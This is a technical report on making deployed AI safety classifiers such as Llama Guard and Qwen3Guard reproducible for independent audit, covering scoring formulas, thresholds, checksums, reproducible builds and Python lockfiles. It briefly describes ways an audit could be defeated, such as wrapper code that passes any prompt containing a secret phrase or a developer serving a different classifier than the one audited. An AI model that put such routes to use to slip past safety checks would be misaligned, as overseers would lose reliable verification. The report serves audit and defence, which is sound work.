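# Reproducible deployment of AI safety classifiers for independent audit

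## What a deployed safety classifier consists of and what an audit asks

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a model that labels text as harmful or acceptable. Companies use one to check what users send to a chatbot, what the chatbot sends back, or both. The surrounding software then lets the text through, blocks it or passes it to a person. Most of the recent ones are language models with extra training. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, describes the usual kind as a model that reads a prompt or a response and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" under a stated policy.

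Two examples are Llama Guard 3 8B, from Meta, and Qwen3Guard-Gen, from Alibaba's Qwen team. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the model files. The "8B" stands for eight billion parameters, the numbers set during training. *UniGuard* (2026) presents a newer classifier but still lists both models among the widely used ones and compares its classifier with them.

A classifier can miss a harmful prompt or wrongly flag a harmless one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Astroware AI, a developer, reports in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) that the smaller of its two models wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones across seven public benchmarks. It adds that most of the apparent misses are due to wrong labels in the benchmarks. That may be right, but someone other than the developer should be able to check such claims.

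In an independent audit, an outside party runs the classifier on a fixed collection of labelled examples, the audit set, and compares the result with a stated requirement. The audit isn't much use unless everyone agrees on what "the classifier" includes. Its decisions depend on the prompt template, the policy text and the threshold as well as the model, so in this report "safety classifier" means all four together. Few researchers have studied how to specify all of this for safety classifiers in particular. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary software and from audits of other classifiers, so it has to be applied with some care.

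### One prompt, from text to decision

In *Tutorial*, LuisVasquezBSC, a user of Hugging Face (the site where most developers publish open-weight models), gave Llama Guard 3 an exchange in which someone has forgotten how to "kill a process in Linux" and an assistant explains the command. The exchange is harmless despite the alarming word "kill."

Software inserts the exchange into a template before passing it to Llama Guard. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for Llama Guard 4, the successor model. It contains an instruction to look for unsafe content, a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line, with the codes of any violated categories on the second. The categories are ordinary text that Meta invites developers to rewrite, so an operator can change the classifier by editing one line of the list, without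 changing the model.

Next, the tokenizer cuts the filled-in template into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses these numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software takes the probability of the token "unsafe" as the score and flags any exchange that scores at or above a threshold, say 0.5. The Linux exchange scored about 0.00004, so the software lets it through.

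According to the model card for Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, users should take the score from the probability at the first token of the answer. A user, LuisVasquezBSC, noticed that the model generates whitespace first and the verdict after it, and fixed the problem by adding the blank lines to the prompt. Two careful people using the same card and model could therefore report different scores. The evidence is one user's post, not a study, but anyone with the files can repeat the test.

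They could also differ over the formula. Google's team, in *ShieldGemma* (2024), trained a classifier to answer "Yes" (a violation) or "No" and turned the two likelihoods into one score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

LL is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token, and T and α are settings that the operator chooses. With T = 1 and α = 0, the values in Google's own evaluation, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Suppose a model gives 0.45 to the harmful label, 0.30 to the harmless one and the remaining 0.25 to other tokens. Meta's method gives a score of 0.45, so the text passes at a threshold of 0.5. Google's gives 0.60, so the software flags it. A well-trained classifier should leave very little probability on other tokens,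 so the gap will usually be small, but an auditor has to know which formula the developer used. T and α can also change decisions at any threshold other than 0.5. They have no effect at exactly 0.5 because the score crosses that value when "Yes" and "No" are equally likely, whatever T and α are.

### Scores and written labels

Qwen3Guard-Gen instead writes its verdict as text, and a few lines of code search the text for the label. In the example on Qwen's model card, the prompt is "How can I make a bomb?" and the model writes that the safety level is "Unsafe" and the category "Violent". The code extracts "Unsafe" as the label. This method produces no score and has no adjustable threshold, but a threshold is still implicit in the choice of label. A model that always writes the likelier of two labels behaves like a score from Google's formula with the threshold fixed at 0.5. Google's team considered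 the lack of an adjustable threshold a defect of earlier classifiers, since operators can't make the filter stricter or laxer.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that labels content safe, unsafe or "controversial", the last for content whose harmfulness depends on context. The operator decides whether controversial content counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). This choice can greatly change the classifier's F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were right. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of user conversations, the 8B model scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The report's headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better mode for each. A deployed classifier has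 to stay in one mode, and either mode alone averages about 86, calculated from the same figures. An auditor who gets 86 for the deployed version has therefore not found an error in the report.

Written labels can also vary by chance. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 60% and the software picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, three runs on the same text would typically return "unsafe" twice and "safe" once, as LuisVasquezBSC points out. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the software pick the most likely token every time. The serving instructions in vLLM's *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B* set it to zero. Qwen's own example code omits the setting, so the software's default applies.

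A model that writes its verdict as text can also produce output that the code around it can't parse. In that case, Qwen's example code returns no label, while the code on the card for IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*, another open-weight classifier, returns "Failed". Neither result determines whether the text is allowed or blocked. The *qwen3 guard* wrapper, one of several that the company Mozilla.ai publishes for classifiers, blocks it. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the University of California San Diego, leaves the choice to whoever builds the application. Wrapper code also partly determines whether a classifier returns a score or a label. For example, Mozilla.ai's *llama guard* wrapper returns only Llama Guard's written label, although Meta describes how to get a score.

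### The layers under a decision

All the parts described so far run on other software, which runs on a particular machine. The table lists the parts in order, from those nearest the decision down to the hardware.

| Layer | What it contains | A change that leaves the model's name the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper code and threshold | Reading of the score or label, the cut-off, handling of unreadable output | "Controversial" now counts as safe |
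| Template and policy text | Instructions and harm categories | Someone rewords a category |
| Model files | Weights, configuration, tokenizer | Someone converts the weights to 8-bit numbers |
| Python packages | Libraries that load and run the model | A newer release replaces an older one |
| System libraries | The C library, Nvidia's CUDA or AMD's ROCm | The operating system updates |
| GPU driver | Software that controls the graphics processor | An administrator upgrades it |
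| Hardware | The processor that does the arithmetic | The service moves to another type of GPU |

The items in the upper rows can change what the classifier counts as harmful. Those in the lower rows mostly affect the order and precision of the arithmetic, which usually matters only when a score is close to the threshold.

Published instructions usually fix very little of this. Qwen's card specifies Transformers, the library that loads the model, at version 4.51.0 or later and recommends the latest. For serving the model to many users, it specifies vLLM 0.9.0 or later. Two auditors who correctly follow the card a year apart will very likely install different software. vLLM also has separate commands for Nvidia and AMD processors, and its AMD version needs Python 3.12, ROCm 7.0 and glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, at version 2.35 or later. The model files can vary too.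 The hosting company Featherless lists *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* as running in FP8, an 8-bit number format, under the name Qwen gave it.

### Checksums

The files published under a model's name can change. About two weeks after IBM opened the Hugging Face repository for *granite-guardian-3.1-8b*, the page listed four commits (recorded sets of changes) and a configuration file of 890 bytes. About two months after the opening, it listed twelve commits, and the configuration file was 791 bytes. One of the new commits corrected a typo in the name of "get_probabilities", the function that computes the risk score in IBM's example code. These changes were not improper and may not have altered any decisions, but the statement "we tested granite-guardian-3.1-8b" does not establish which version someone tested.

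A checksum identifies the exact contents of a file. A program computes this short value from the file's bytes with a cryptographic hash function, most often SHA-256. The SHA-256 value of "hello" begins 2cf24dba5fb0a30e, while the value of "Hello" begins 185f8db32271fe25. The full value is always 64 characters long, whether the input is five letters or the roughly 16 gigabytes that eight billion parameters take up at two bytes each. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 value. So if the developer records the checksum of the weights at the time of the test, an auditor can compute the checksum of a downloaded copy, and a match means that the two files are identical, byte for byte.

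A mismatch is less informative than a match. Correcting a comment changes a file's checksum, as does replacing the weights, so the auditor learns that something differs but not whether the difference matters. A match doesn't show that the file is good or that the recorded checksum is trustworthy, since a developer who can quietly rewrite the record can make any file match. Checksums also apply only to files. They cover the top five layers of the table and the driver's installation files, but not the processor or a threshold that an operator types in by hand when starting the service.

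### What an auditor asks

In a hypothetical audit, a developer submits a safety classifier with eight billion parameters and a threshold of 0.5. The audit set has 10,000 prompts, 2,000 of them harmful and 8,000 benign. To pass, the classifier must catch at least 92.0% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flag at most 5% of the benign ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Rate | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
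| 2,000 harmful prompts | 1,840 | 160 | 92.0% caught | at least 92.0% |
| 8,000 benign prompts | 240 | 7,760 | 3.0% wrongly flagged | at most 5% |

The classifier passes, and its error rates are not far from those that Astroware AI reports for its real one. It could flag another 160 benign prompts and still pass, but it would fail if it caught one fewer harmful prompt, because 1,839 is a rate of 91.95%. Real changes to a classifier can easily have a larger effect than that. When Meta converted Llama Guard 3 to 8-bit numbers, the share of harmful English prompts that it caught fell from 94.3% to 93.9%, while false alarms fell from 5.7% to 4.5%. Meta fairly calls the effect on performance very small, but the same loss of 0.4 percentage points here would reduce the number of harmful prompts caught to 1,832, and the classifier would fail the audit.

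Suppose now that the developer publishes the pass, and an outside auditor wants to know what it is worth. The auditor has three questions.

1. Is this the software that the developer tested?
2. Does testing it again give the same result?
3. Is it the software now in use?

To establish that the software is the same as the software that was tested, the auditor needs a record made at the time of the test. The record needs to cover as many layers as possible, including file checksums, the exact wording of the template and policy, and the threshold. A developer who kept only the model's name cannot show that the software is the same, even if the test was honest.

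Rerunning the audit set is a separate check from comparing the files, and neither can replace the other. If the original run caught 1,840 harmful prompts, a classifier with identical files might catch 1,838 on a different processor, and a different model might happen to catch 1,840. It also has to be clear beforehand whether "the same result" means the same scores, the same decisions or only a pass again.

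An outside auditor will find it hardest to establish what runs on the developer's servers. The developer could hand over an exact copy of the tested classifier and serve customers with a different one. This can happen without bad faith, for example if an engineer updates a package a month after the audit, or a hosting company switches to 8-bit weights to save money. The auditor's copy would still match every recorded checksum and still catch 1,840 prompts, but users would be getting decisions from a different version. To detect this, the auditor needs some way to observe the running service, and whether they have one depends on the contract and the law.

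## What "reproducible" means for a build, a decision and a verdict

A developer who calls a safety classifier "reproducible" could mean that an outsider can rebuild its software exactly, that an outsider would get the same decisions from it, or only that it would pass the audit again. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

### Identical builds

A build turns source code into files that a computer can run. For a classifier, the main output is often a container image, a stored filesystem with the program and its libraries. The usual definition of "reproducible" comes from *Definitions*, a page by Reproducible Builds, the non-profit project that popularized the idea. A build is reproducible if "any party can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts" from "the same source code, build environment and build instructions". Artifacts are the main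 outputs, such as programs, packages or filesystem images, and usually exclude build logs. Builders normally compare copies by checksum.

Whoever claims that a build is reproducible also specifies which artifacts count and which attributes of the build environment have to match, such as dependency versions or language settings. A classifier's developer could specify only the wrapper code and leave out the library that runs the model. Another could specify the whole image but require builders to set their clocks to a particular date. Both claims could meet the definition, but the first covers much less of the software behind a decision, so an auditor needs to read the specification as well as the claim.

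*Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) uses a stricter definition. Once people agree on the versions of the source code and its dependencies, every build must produce identical files "no matter the environment". The Linux distribution Debian tests for this by building each package twice and varying more than 30 features of the environment, including the clock, which runs 18 months ahead for the second build. A program that records its own build date would fail this test, but it could meet the project's definition if its developers declared the date to be part of the environment.

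A build that anyone could reproduce is also different from one that somebody has reproduced. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), calls the second kind a "verified reproducible build". An audit needs a verified build, because nobody knows whether a build can be reproduced until an independent party tries.

Reproducible builds have the fairly narrow purpose of exposing tampering during compilation. Most people run programs that someone else compiled, so an attacker who controls the compiling machine can alter a program without touching its source code. If several independent builders get the same file, the attacker would have had to compromise all of them. Reproducible Builds explains that a builder whose result differs then attracts suspicion. But a classifier's build normally copies already trained weights into the image, so rebuilding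 the image doesn't repeat the training, and a match is no evidence about how the developer produced the weights.

### Weaker matches between builds

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, describe two weaker senses of "reproducible" for images built with Docker, the most widely used container software. Functional reproducibility requires the rebuilt image to contain the same components at the same versions. People who only need compatible software can relax this to the same minor version, so that 2.4.1 matches 2.4.3, or even the same major version. Rebuildability only requires the recipe to run to the end and produce an image. In its drafting notes, Reproducible Builds (2016) proposed the term "equivalent builds" for builds that are similar according to some algorithm. This term is informative only if the person using it names the algorithm.

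Malka and colleagues measured functional reproducibility by comparing lists of installed packages, which they extracted with a tool that reads package managers' records. Despite the name, this doesn't directly test what the software does. The method is sensible for thousands of unrelated images, but it would miss a lot in a classifier. An engineer could replace the weights or raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 without changing any package's version.

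Rebuildability guarantees even less. A recipe that specifies only a minimum version of a library, as Qwen's instructions do, could build successfully every year but install a different version each time.

### Matches between results

An auditor can also compare the classifier's outputs without comparing the builds. In the hypothetical audit, the classifier caught 1,840 of the 2,000 harmful prompts at a threshold of 0.5, just enough to pass. A second run could match the first at any of three levels.

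| Level | What has to match | A difference that would still count as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The number for every prompt | None |
| Decisions | Flagged or let through, for every prompt | A prompt scores 0.71 in one run and 0.70 in the other |
| Verdict | Pass or fail | The classifier catches 1,843 harmful prompts instead of 1,840 |

If the threshold, audit set and requirement stay the same, equal scores guarantee equal decisions, and equal decisions guarantee the same verdict. The reverse isn't true. In the extreme case, the second run could catch all 160 harmful prompts that the first missed, and miss 160 that the first caught. That would flip 320 decisions, but the catch rate would still be 92.0% and the classifier would still pass.

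*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) makes a similar division for scientific experiments. An experiment is "outcome reproducible" if a second team gets the same raw output, which in the paper's machine-learning example is the label for each image. It is "analysis reproducible" if the outputs differ but support the same analysis, and "interpretation reproducible" if only the conclusion is the same. In this scheme, a safety classifier's decisions are the outcomes, its error rates are the analysis, and the verdict is the interpretation.

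In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran fairness audits, which compare how often a model selects people from different groups, and found many more changed decisions than changed verdicts. Their models judged records about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission, so the numbers don't transfer to safety classifiers. Counting changed decisions and changed verdicts separately is still useful for a safety classifier with a threshold, because it also turns a score into a decision and many decisions into a verdict.

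### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

Scientists have standard words for some of these distinctions, but they disagree about what the words mean. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) catalogued publications from many fields and found three usages. Some publications use "reproduce" for getting the same results from the original data and code, and "replicate" for reaching the same finding in a new study. Others swap the two words or use them interchangeably.

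The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), it swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match those of other fields. A badge from April 2020 can therefore have the same wording as one from June 2020 but the opposite meaning.

In metrology, the science of measurement, JCGM's international vocabulary defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one with the same procedure, operators, equipment and place over a short period. A reproducibility condition involves different places, operators and measuring systems. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) instead defines reproducibility as consistent results from the original data and code, and replicability as consistent results from studies that each collect their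 own data.

The table applies these definitions to a classifier audit.

| What happens | Metrology | ACM until May 2020 | ACM since then | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reruns its own audit on the same machine | Repeatability | Repeatability | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
| An auditor reruns it elsewhere with the developer's files and audit set | Reproducibility | Replicability | Reproducibility | Reproducibility |
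| An auditor tests the classifier with new prompts and independently written test code | Reproducibility | Reproducibility | Replicability | Replicability |

Barba advises defining the terms every time. For an audit, it also helps to specify what was reproduced. A build is reproduced when a second, independent build produces bit-for-bit identical output. A result is reproduced when a second run of the audit returns the same scores, decisions or verdict, whichever the parties declared beforehand.

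Rerunning the developer's program on the same hardware is an easy way for an auditor to find out whether the developer misreported the result or tested another version. Gundersen argues that such a rerun has "little if any value" because it only means someone else pushes the button. That seems right for science, where the aim is to learn something general rather than to check one developer's report. A scientific result is more convincing if it survives a change of equipment.

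### Four cases

The first case is a backdoor that every builder reproduces. In February 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils, a compression library found on most Linux systems, that let an attacker run commands on vulnerable servers. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in two files that looked like test data, and a script in the release archive extracted it when Linux distributions built their packages. Two builders who started from that archive and followed the same reproducible process would have produced identical libraries containing the backdoor. Their matching checksums would have been evidence that nobody had tampered with the compilation, but not that the library was safe.

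Malka (2025) argues in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that reproducible builds could have caught the attack. That depends on what the builders treat as the source code. The Reproducible Builds definition allows either a copy of the project's repository or a release archive. According to the disclosure on the Openwall security mailing list (2024), one part of the backdoor was only in the release archives, so a build from the repository should have produced a different library than a build from an archive. Poor checking of the archives against the repository helped the attack succeed, according to the blog post *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025).

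But if Jia Tan had put the script in the repository as well, even that comparison would have found a match. Lamb and Zacchiroli accept this limit and say that trust in the source comes from auditing it or, more often, from trusting its developers. A safety classifier could have the same problem if its wrapper code let through every prompt with a secret phrase. Every rebuilt image would contain that code, and the audit would miss it unless the audit set included the phrase.

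In the second case, an old image still runs but nobody can rebuild it. Malka and colleagues retrieved 1,541 images that developers had built in 2023 and tried to rebuild each one from its recipe. For 425 of them, they had the old image but no rebuilt one. If a classifier's image is in this state, an auditor can still start it, run the 10,000 prompts and reproduce the result, perhaps down to the last score. But the auditor can't confirm that the image came from the developer's published source code, and reviewing the image directly is much harder than reviewing source code. Because the result is reproducible but the build isn't, the auditor can check a reported catch rate but would have difficulty finding a hidden rule.

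In the third case, the decisions are the same even though the builds differ. Patrakov (2024) compared two Arch Linux packages of XZ Utils, one supposedly vulnerable and one supposedly fixed. The library files differed, but disassembling them produced identical machine instructions. He concluded that neither contained the backdoor and asked someone else to check. Because he compared the instructions but not all the data in the files, the result was strong evidence, but not proof, that the libraries behaved the same way. Harmless differences of this kind are common, and Lamb and Zacchiroli name timestamps as the biggest source of builds that don't match.

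In an example closer to classifiers, Zhang and Chu ran a language model with four billion parameters on two Nvidia processors and one from AMD. The AMD processor needs a different build of the software that runs the model. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, all 204,204 decisions were the same on all three processors. An auditor who rejected the AMD version because its checksums differed would have rejected a classifier that made all the same decisions.

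The fourth case is the reverse, in which identical files give different decisions. Zhang and Chu kept the model's weights, the records, the threshold and the audit code fixed, and switched on TF32, a faster mode that rounds numbers before multiplying them. This flipped 41 of the 204,204 decisions on one Nvidia processor and 39 on another. The overlap they report implies that only 22 of the flips were common to both. Although the runs with and without TF32 differed in a setting, and so arguably in software, some programs choose this setting by default according to the processor. TensorFlow, for example, turns TF32 on for newer Nvidia processors, so one unchanged image can use different arithmetic on two machines.

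None of these flips changed a verdict in Zhang and Chu's planned tests. In a later analysis, they weighted the records to represent the surveyed population, and one audit went from a pass to a fail. The gap between men and women, which had a limit of 0.05, moved from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one processor and 0.0503 on the other. Verdicts this close to the limit are unusual, but the hypothetical safety audit is also this close, because the classifier would fail if it caught one fewer prompt.

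### From equal checksums to an audit result

When a developer argues that an audit still applies because the checksums match, the argument usually has three premises:

1. Equal checksums mean equal software.
2. Equal software behaves equally.
3. Equal behavior carries the audit result over.

The first premise holds for files if the auditor computes both checksums. But "software" can include more than the files. A checksum of the image doesn't cover a threshold that an operator sets at startup, or policy text that the classifier fetches from another server. The auditor can rely on the premise only if the developer has listed everything that affects a decision and the checksums cover all of it.

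The second premise needs more conditions, as the TF32 experiment shows. Zhang and Chu use the term "execution contract" for the settings and hardware that fix a model's arithmetic. They want the record of a contract to include the numerical precision, the software versions and the way the system groups inputs into batches. A change to any of these, or to the processor or its driver, reopens the audit. They admit that none of the records in their own study meets this standard. For a classifier that writes its label as text, the auditor also has to check that the software doesn't choose words at random.

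The auditor can use a weaker version of the second premise by declaring a list of acceptable contracts, running the audit under each and checking whether the verdict changes. Zhang and Chu call a verdict "numerically robust" if it is the same in every run and "contract-dependent" otherwise. This method doesn't require equal behavior, but the conclusion covers only the contracts on the list.

The third premise is true almost by definition if the prompts, labels and requirement stay the same, because identical decisions on the same 10,000 prompts give identical error rates. But the classifier may not catch 92.0% of the harmful prompts that real users send, since they may write in other languages or use tricks that the audit set lacks. Even if the 2,000 harmful prompts were a random sample of real ones, the usual 95% margin of error would put the true rate between about 91% and 93%. The pass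 could therefore be perfectly reproducible and still be partly due to luck in the choice of prompts. Zhang and Chu make the same point about their audits, where a verdict can be numerically robust but statistically unsettled.

Even when all three premises hold, they establish only that the old result applies to the new copy. Gundersen argues that repeating an experiment increases confidence in its result, but that only new and different experiments add evidence for the hypothesis behind it. If the people who labelled the audit set marked 100 harmless prompts as harmful, every rerun would repeat their mistake. Similarly, a classifier's build can be reproducible bit for bit even if the classifier misses most harmful prompts.

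## Pinned dependencies and lockfile checksums

The Python packages a classifier depends on can easily change without anyone deciding to change them, since instructions like Qwen's set only a minimum version. Pinning means naming one exact version or checksum of a component instead of a range. A lockfile does this for every package, usually with a checksum for each file. The evidence here comes from ordinary Python software, but it applies well to classifiers because their packages are installed with the same tools.

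### How an installer chooses versions

A developer normally lists only the packages that a program uses directly. Those packages need other packages (indirect dependencies), so the installer has to find versions that all work together, a step called dependency resolution.

The Python Packaging Authority (PyPA) maintains pip, Python's standard package installer. In pip's manual, *Dependency Resolution* explains how pip chooses package versions, using an imaginary package called "tea" that needs "hot-water", "spoon" and "cup". pip picks the most recent version of tea and reads its list of dependencies. It then does the same for each dependency, and for their dependencies in turn. If two packages need incompatible versions of a third, pip goes back and tries an older version of something it has already chosen.

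pip can't work out the full tree in advance. It often has to download a package to learn what the package needs, and Debian's copy of the manual adds that pip has to build some packages first. There are usually many valid combinations. Astral's *Resolver internals*, which documents a competing installer called uv, says that uv also generally prefers the latest versions.

The result therefore depends on what the package index offers at that moment. For most Python users, this is the Python Package Index (PyPI). Suppose a requirements file has one line, which pins cattrs at version 24.1.2. That version, released in September 2024, needs another package, attrs, and accepts attrs 25.1.0, which appeared on 25 January 2025. Someone who installed from the file on 10 January 2025 would have got an older attrs, and someone who installed on 10 February would have got 25.1.0, although both followed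 the file exactly. A classifier usually has dozens of indirect dependencies, so many of them can change in a month.

The command "pip freeze" lists every installed package with its exact version, including indirect dependencies. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that this list isn't a lockfile because it has no checksums. Anyone who installs from it still has to trust the index to supply the right file for each version.

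If a developer kept only a list of direct dependencies, an auditor can try to reconstruct the rest. *What's new in pip 26.0* (2026) describes a new option that makes pip ignore everything uploaded after a given date, which the auditor can set to the date of the original test. The result is only a reasonable guess, because someone may have deleted a package since then, or the developer may have installed from an old cache.

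### A lockfile entry

For years, each Python tool had its own lockfile format. *PEP 751* (Cannon, 2024) proposed a common one, pylock.toml, which became a Python standard in March 2025. The following entry is adapted from the example in PyPA's *pylock.toml Specification*, with the checksums and one file name shortened and the download addresses and upload times removed.

```toml
lock-version = '1.0'
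requires-python = '== 3.12.*'
created-by = 'mousebender'
packages = [
  { name = 'numpy', version = '2.2.3', wheels = [
    { name = 'numpy-2.2.3-cp312-cp312-win_amd64.whl', size = 12626357, hashes = { sha256 = '83807d44…' } },
    { name = 'numpy-2.2.3-cp312-cp312-manylinux…x86_64.whl', size = 16116679, hashes = { sha256 = '3b787adb…' } },
  ] },
]
```

The top three lines give the format version, the Python versions the lockfile supports and the tool that wrote it. The rest describes NumPy, a library for numerical work, at version 2.2.3. A wheel is a ready-to-install package, and NumPy has a different one for each platform. In the file names, "cp312" stands for the standard Python 3.12, "win_amd64" for 64-bit Windows and "manylinux" for most Linux systems. The size is in bytes.

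The checksum is required for a wheel, but the size, upload time and download address are optional. A full lockfile has an entry like this for every direct and indirect dependency, so the installer has no versions left to choose. The lockfile can also record which packages depend on which others, but PyPA forbids installers from using that information.

### A checked install

An install from a lockfile has six steps.

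1. **Lock.** The developer runs a tool that resolves all the dependencies once.
2. **Record.** The tool writes the exact version and the checksum of each file into the lockfile, which the developer stores with the source code.
3. **Download.** On another machine, perhaps a year later, the installer reads the lockfile, selects the wheel for that machine and downloads it.
4. **Hash.** The installer computes the SHA-256 value of the bytes it received.
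5. **Compare.** It checks this value, and the size if there is one, against the lockfile.
6. **Refuse.** If anything differs, it stops with an error and doesn't install the package.

If an installer rejects a package because its checksum doesn't match the lockfile, someone may have tampered with the file, the download may have failed partway, or the index may now have a different file under the same name. The cause isn't clear from the mismatch alone, so somebody has to investigate.

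pip has been able to do something similar since long before pylock.toml. PyPA's *Secure installs* describes its hash-checking mode, in which the developer adds one or more checksums to each line of an ordinary requirements file. The mode is all or nothing. If one line has a checksum, pip requires an exact version and a checksum for every package, including indirect dependencies, because an attacker could otherwise use the one package without a checksum.

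PyPI also sends a checksum with each download link, but PyPA doesn't count it towards this requirement. That checksum can reveal a corrupted download, but an attacker who controlled the index could change it along with the file. The developer's own checksum is useful because it doesn't come from the index.

The main difference between the two methods is how the installer finds the file. A requirements file attaches a set of acceptable checksums to a version, and pip checks the index to see which files exist. A pylock.toml file names the files, so the installer can choose one without consulting the index. Pip only recently added support for installing from pylock.toml, in version 26.1, and Stéphane's *Announcement* warned that the feature was experimental and that later versions might remove it.

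An auditor should ask for the install command as well as the requirements file. Pip 26.2 added an option, "--no-require-hashes", that turns off the all-or-nothing rule. Pip then checks only the packages that have checksums, so a file with checksums on 60 of its 61 lines would install without an error. The opposite option, "--require-hashes", enforces the rule even if the file has no checksums.

### The checksum of the lockfile itself

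The checksums in a lockfile protect the package files but not the lockfile itself. After an audit, a developer could replace NumPy 2.2.3 in the lockfile with another version and enter the new file's checksum, and every later install would succeed.

An audit report can cite the SHA-256 hash of the lockfile itself, so readers can detect any later edit to the file.

| | Checksums inside the lockfile | Checksum of the lockfile |
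|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One package file each | The whole list |
| Who compares it | The installer, at every install | The auditor or a reader of the report |
| What a match shows | The downloaded file is the one on the list | The list is the one that the report cites |
| What a match leaves open | Whether someone edited the list | Whether anyone installed from the list |

A reader who has the report can confirm that a lockfile is the right one, and the checksums in the lockfile then identify every package file. This works only if the report is kept somewhere the developer can't quietly edit it, such as the auditor's own website.

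Lockfile checksums can differ even when the packages are the same. In PyPA's example, the tool that generated the lockfile also recorded when it ran, to the microsecond. Running it again a minute later would very probably select the same packages but produce a different checksum. Git can also change the checksum on Windows by converting line endings. If the checksums differ, the auditor should compare the two lockfiles entry by entry before drawing any conclusion.

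### What a lockfile leaves open

Two people can install from the same lockfile without errors and still end up with different software. The most common reason is probably that some packages come as source code, which the installer has to build. The lockfile's checksum covers the source archive but not the result of the build or the tools that produced it. By default, pip fetches the build tools separately and takes the newest versions the package allows.

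Developers can pin build tools too, but the method recently changed. Many used a constraints file, which lists permitted versions. According to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2, ordinary constraints files no longer affect build tools, and developers need the separate option "--build-constraint". Anyone who upgraded pip without reading the announcement may have lost those pins.

Builds often differ even with the same tools. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (Benedetti et al., 2026) reports that only 12.2% of 4,000 PyPI packages came out identical when built twice under varied conditions. Most of the differences were harmless, since timestamps in the package archive were the dominant cause in 87.7% of the failures, and small patches to the packaging tools raised the share of identical builds to 98%.

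pip's cache is another complication. If pip built a package from source months ago, it can reuse that build after checking only the checksum of the original source archive. The simplest solution is the option "--only-binary :all:", which makes pip reject source packages. If a package has no suitable wheel, the developer can build one, keep it and put its checksum in the lockfile.

Wheels cause a smaller problem because one version of a package can have several. With the NumPy entry above, an auditor on Windows and a developer on Linux would install different files from the same lockfile, and both would pass the check. The audit report should therefore name the wheels the auditor installed. A lockfile may also not work on another platform. According to Arch Linux's manual page *pip lock*, pip's locking command guarantees its result only for the Python version and platform on which it ran.

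If a requirements file pins versions but not checksums, someone could add a new wheel to an old release, and pip might install it instead of the original file. PyPI has made this harder by rejecting new files for any release more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026).

Wheels for graphics processors (GPUs) need particular care. PyTorch, the library that does the arithmetic for most open-weight models, has separate builds for CPUs, for several versions of Nvidia's CUDA and for AMD's ROCm. The builds can share a version number and differ only in a label after a plus sign, as in "2.6.0+cu124". Python's version rules ignore that label unless the requirement includes it, so any of these builds can satisfy "torch==2.6.0", but a checksum distinguishes them. The standard conditions in a lockfile generally describe the operating system and Python version but not the GPU, so a developer who uses both Nvidia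 and AMD GPUs will usually need a lockfile for each. Neither covers the GPU driver, which isn't a Python package.

A lockfile also can't restore a package file that is no longer available for download. When PyPI quarantines a package after an attack, the good versions can become unavailable along with the bad ones. HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes how, in March 2026, nobody could download any version of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models. Another package, guardrails-ai, was similarly quarantined in May, and OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* advised users to install a safe version from GitHub. That gets a service running again, but the service then uses a fresh build from source instead of a wheel with a known checksum. The instructions also identify the source by a tag, which maintainers can usually move to other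 code.

An auditor can avoid this by keeping a copy of every package file. PyPA's *Repeatable Installs* calls such a collection a wheelhouse and explains how to install from one without contacting the index. It doesn't matter much who stores the copies, because the lockfile's checksums will expose any change to them. The copies typically work only on one type of operating system and processor.

An old environment can contain packages that aren't in the lockfile, because pip adds and replaces packages but doesn't remove the ones a lockfile omits. If a package is already installed at the right version, pip normally skips it without checking its files. An engineer could edit NumPy's installed code by hand, run the locked install again and see no error. Auditors should therefore install into an empty environment and then compare the installed packages with the lockfile. Container images help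 because each build starts from a defined set of files.

The developer's own wrapper code may not have a checksum either. Developers often install it from a local folder, and pylock.toml records only the folder's location. pip's hash-checking mode rejects local folders, which is one reason for the new option to relax that mode. The missing checksum is a serious omission for a classifier because the wrapper reads the score and applies the threshold. The auditor needs to identify that code separately, for example by its Git commit.

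### Compromised packages in AI serving

A lockfile made while a malicious release is on the package index will contain the malicious file's correct checksum, so every later install from that lockfile will accept the file as valid. Several attacks in 2026 on packages used to run AI models show when this could happen and which pins would have helped.

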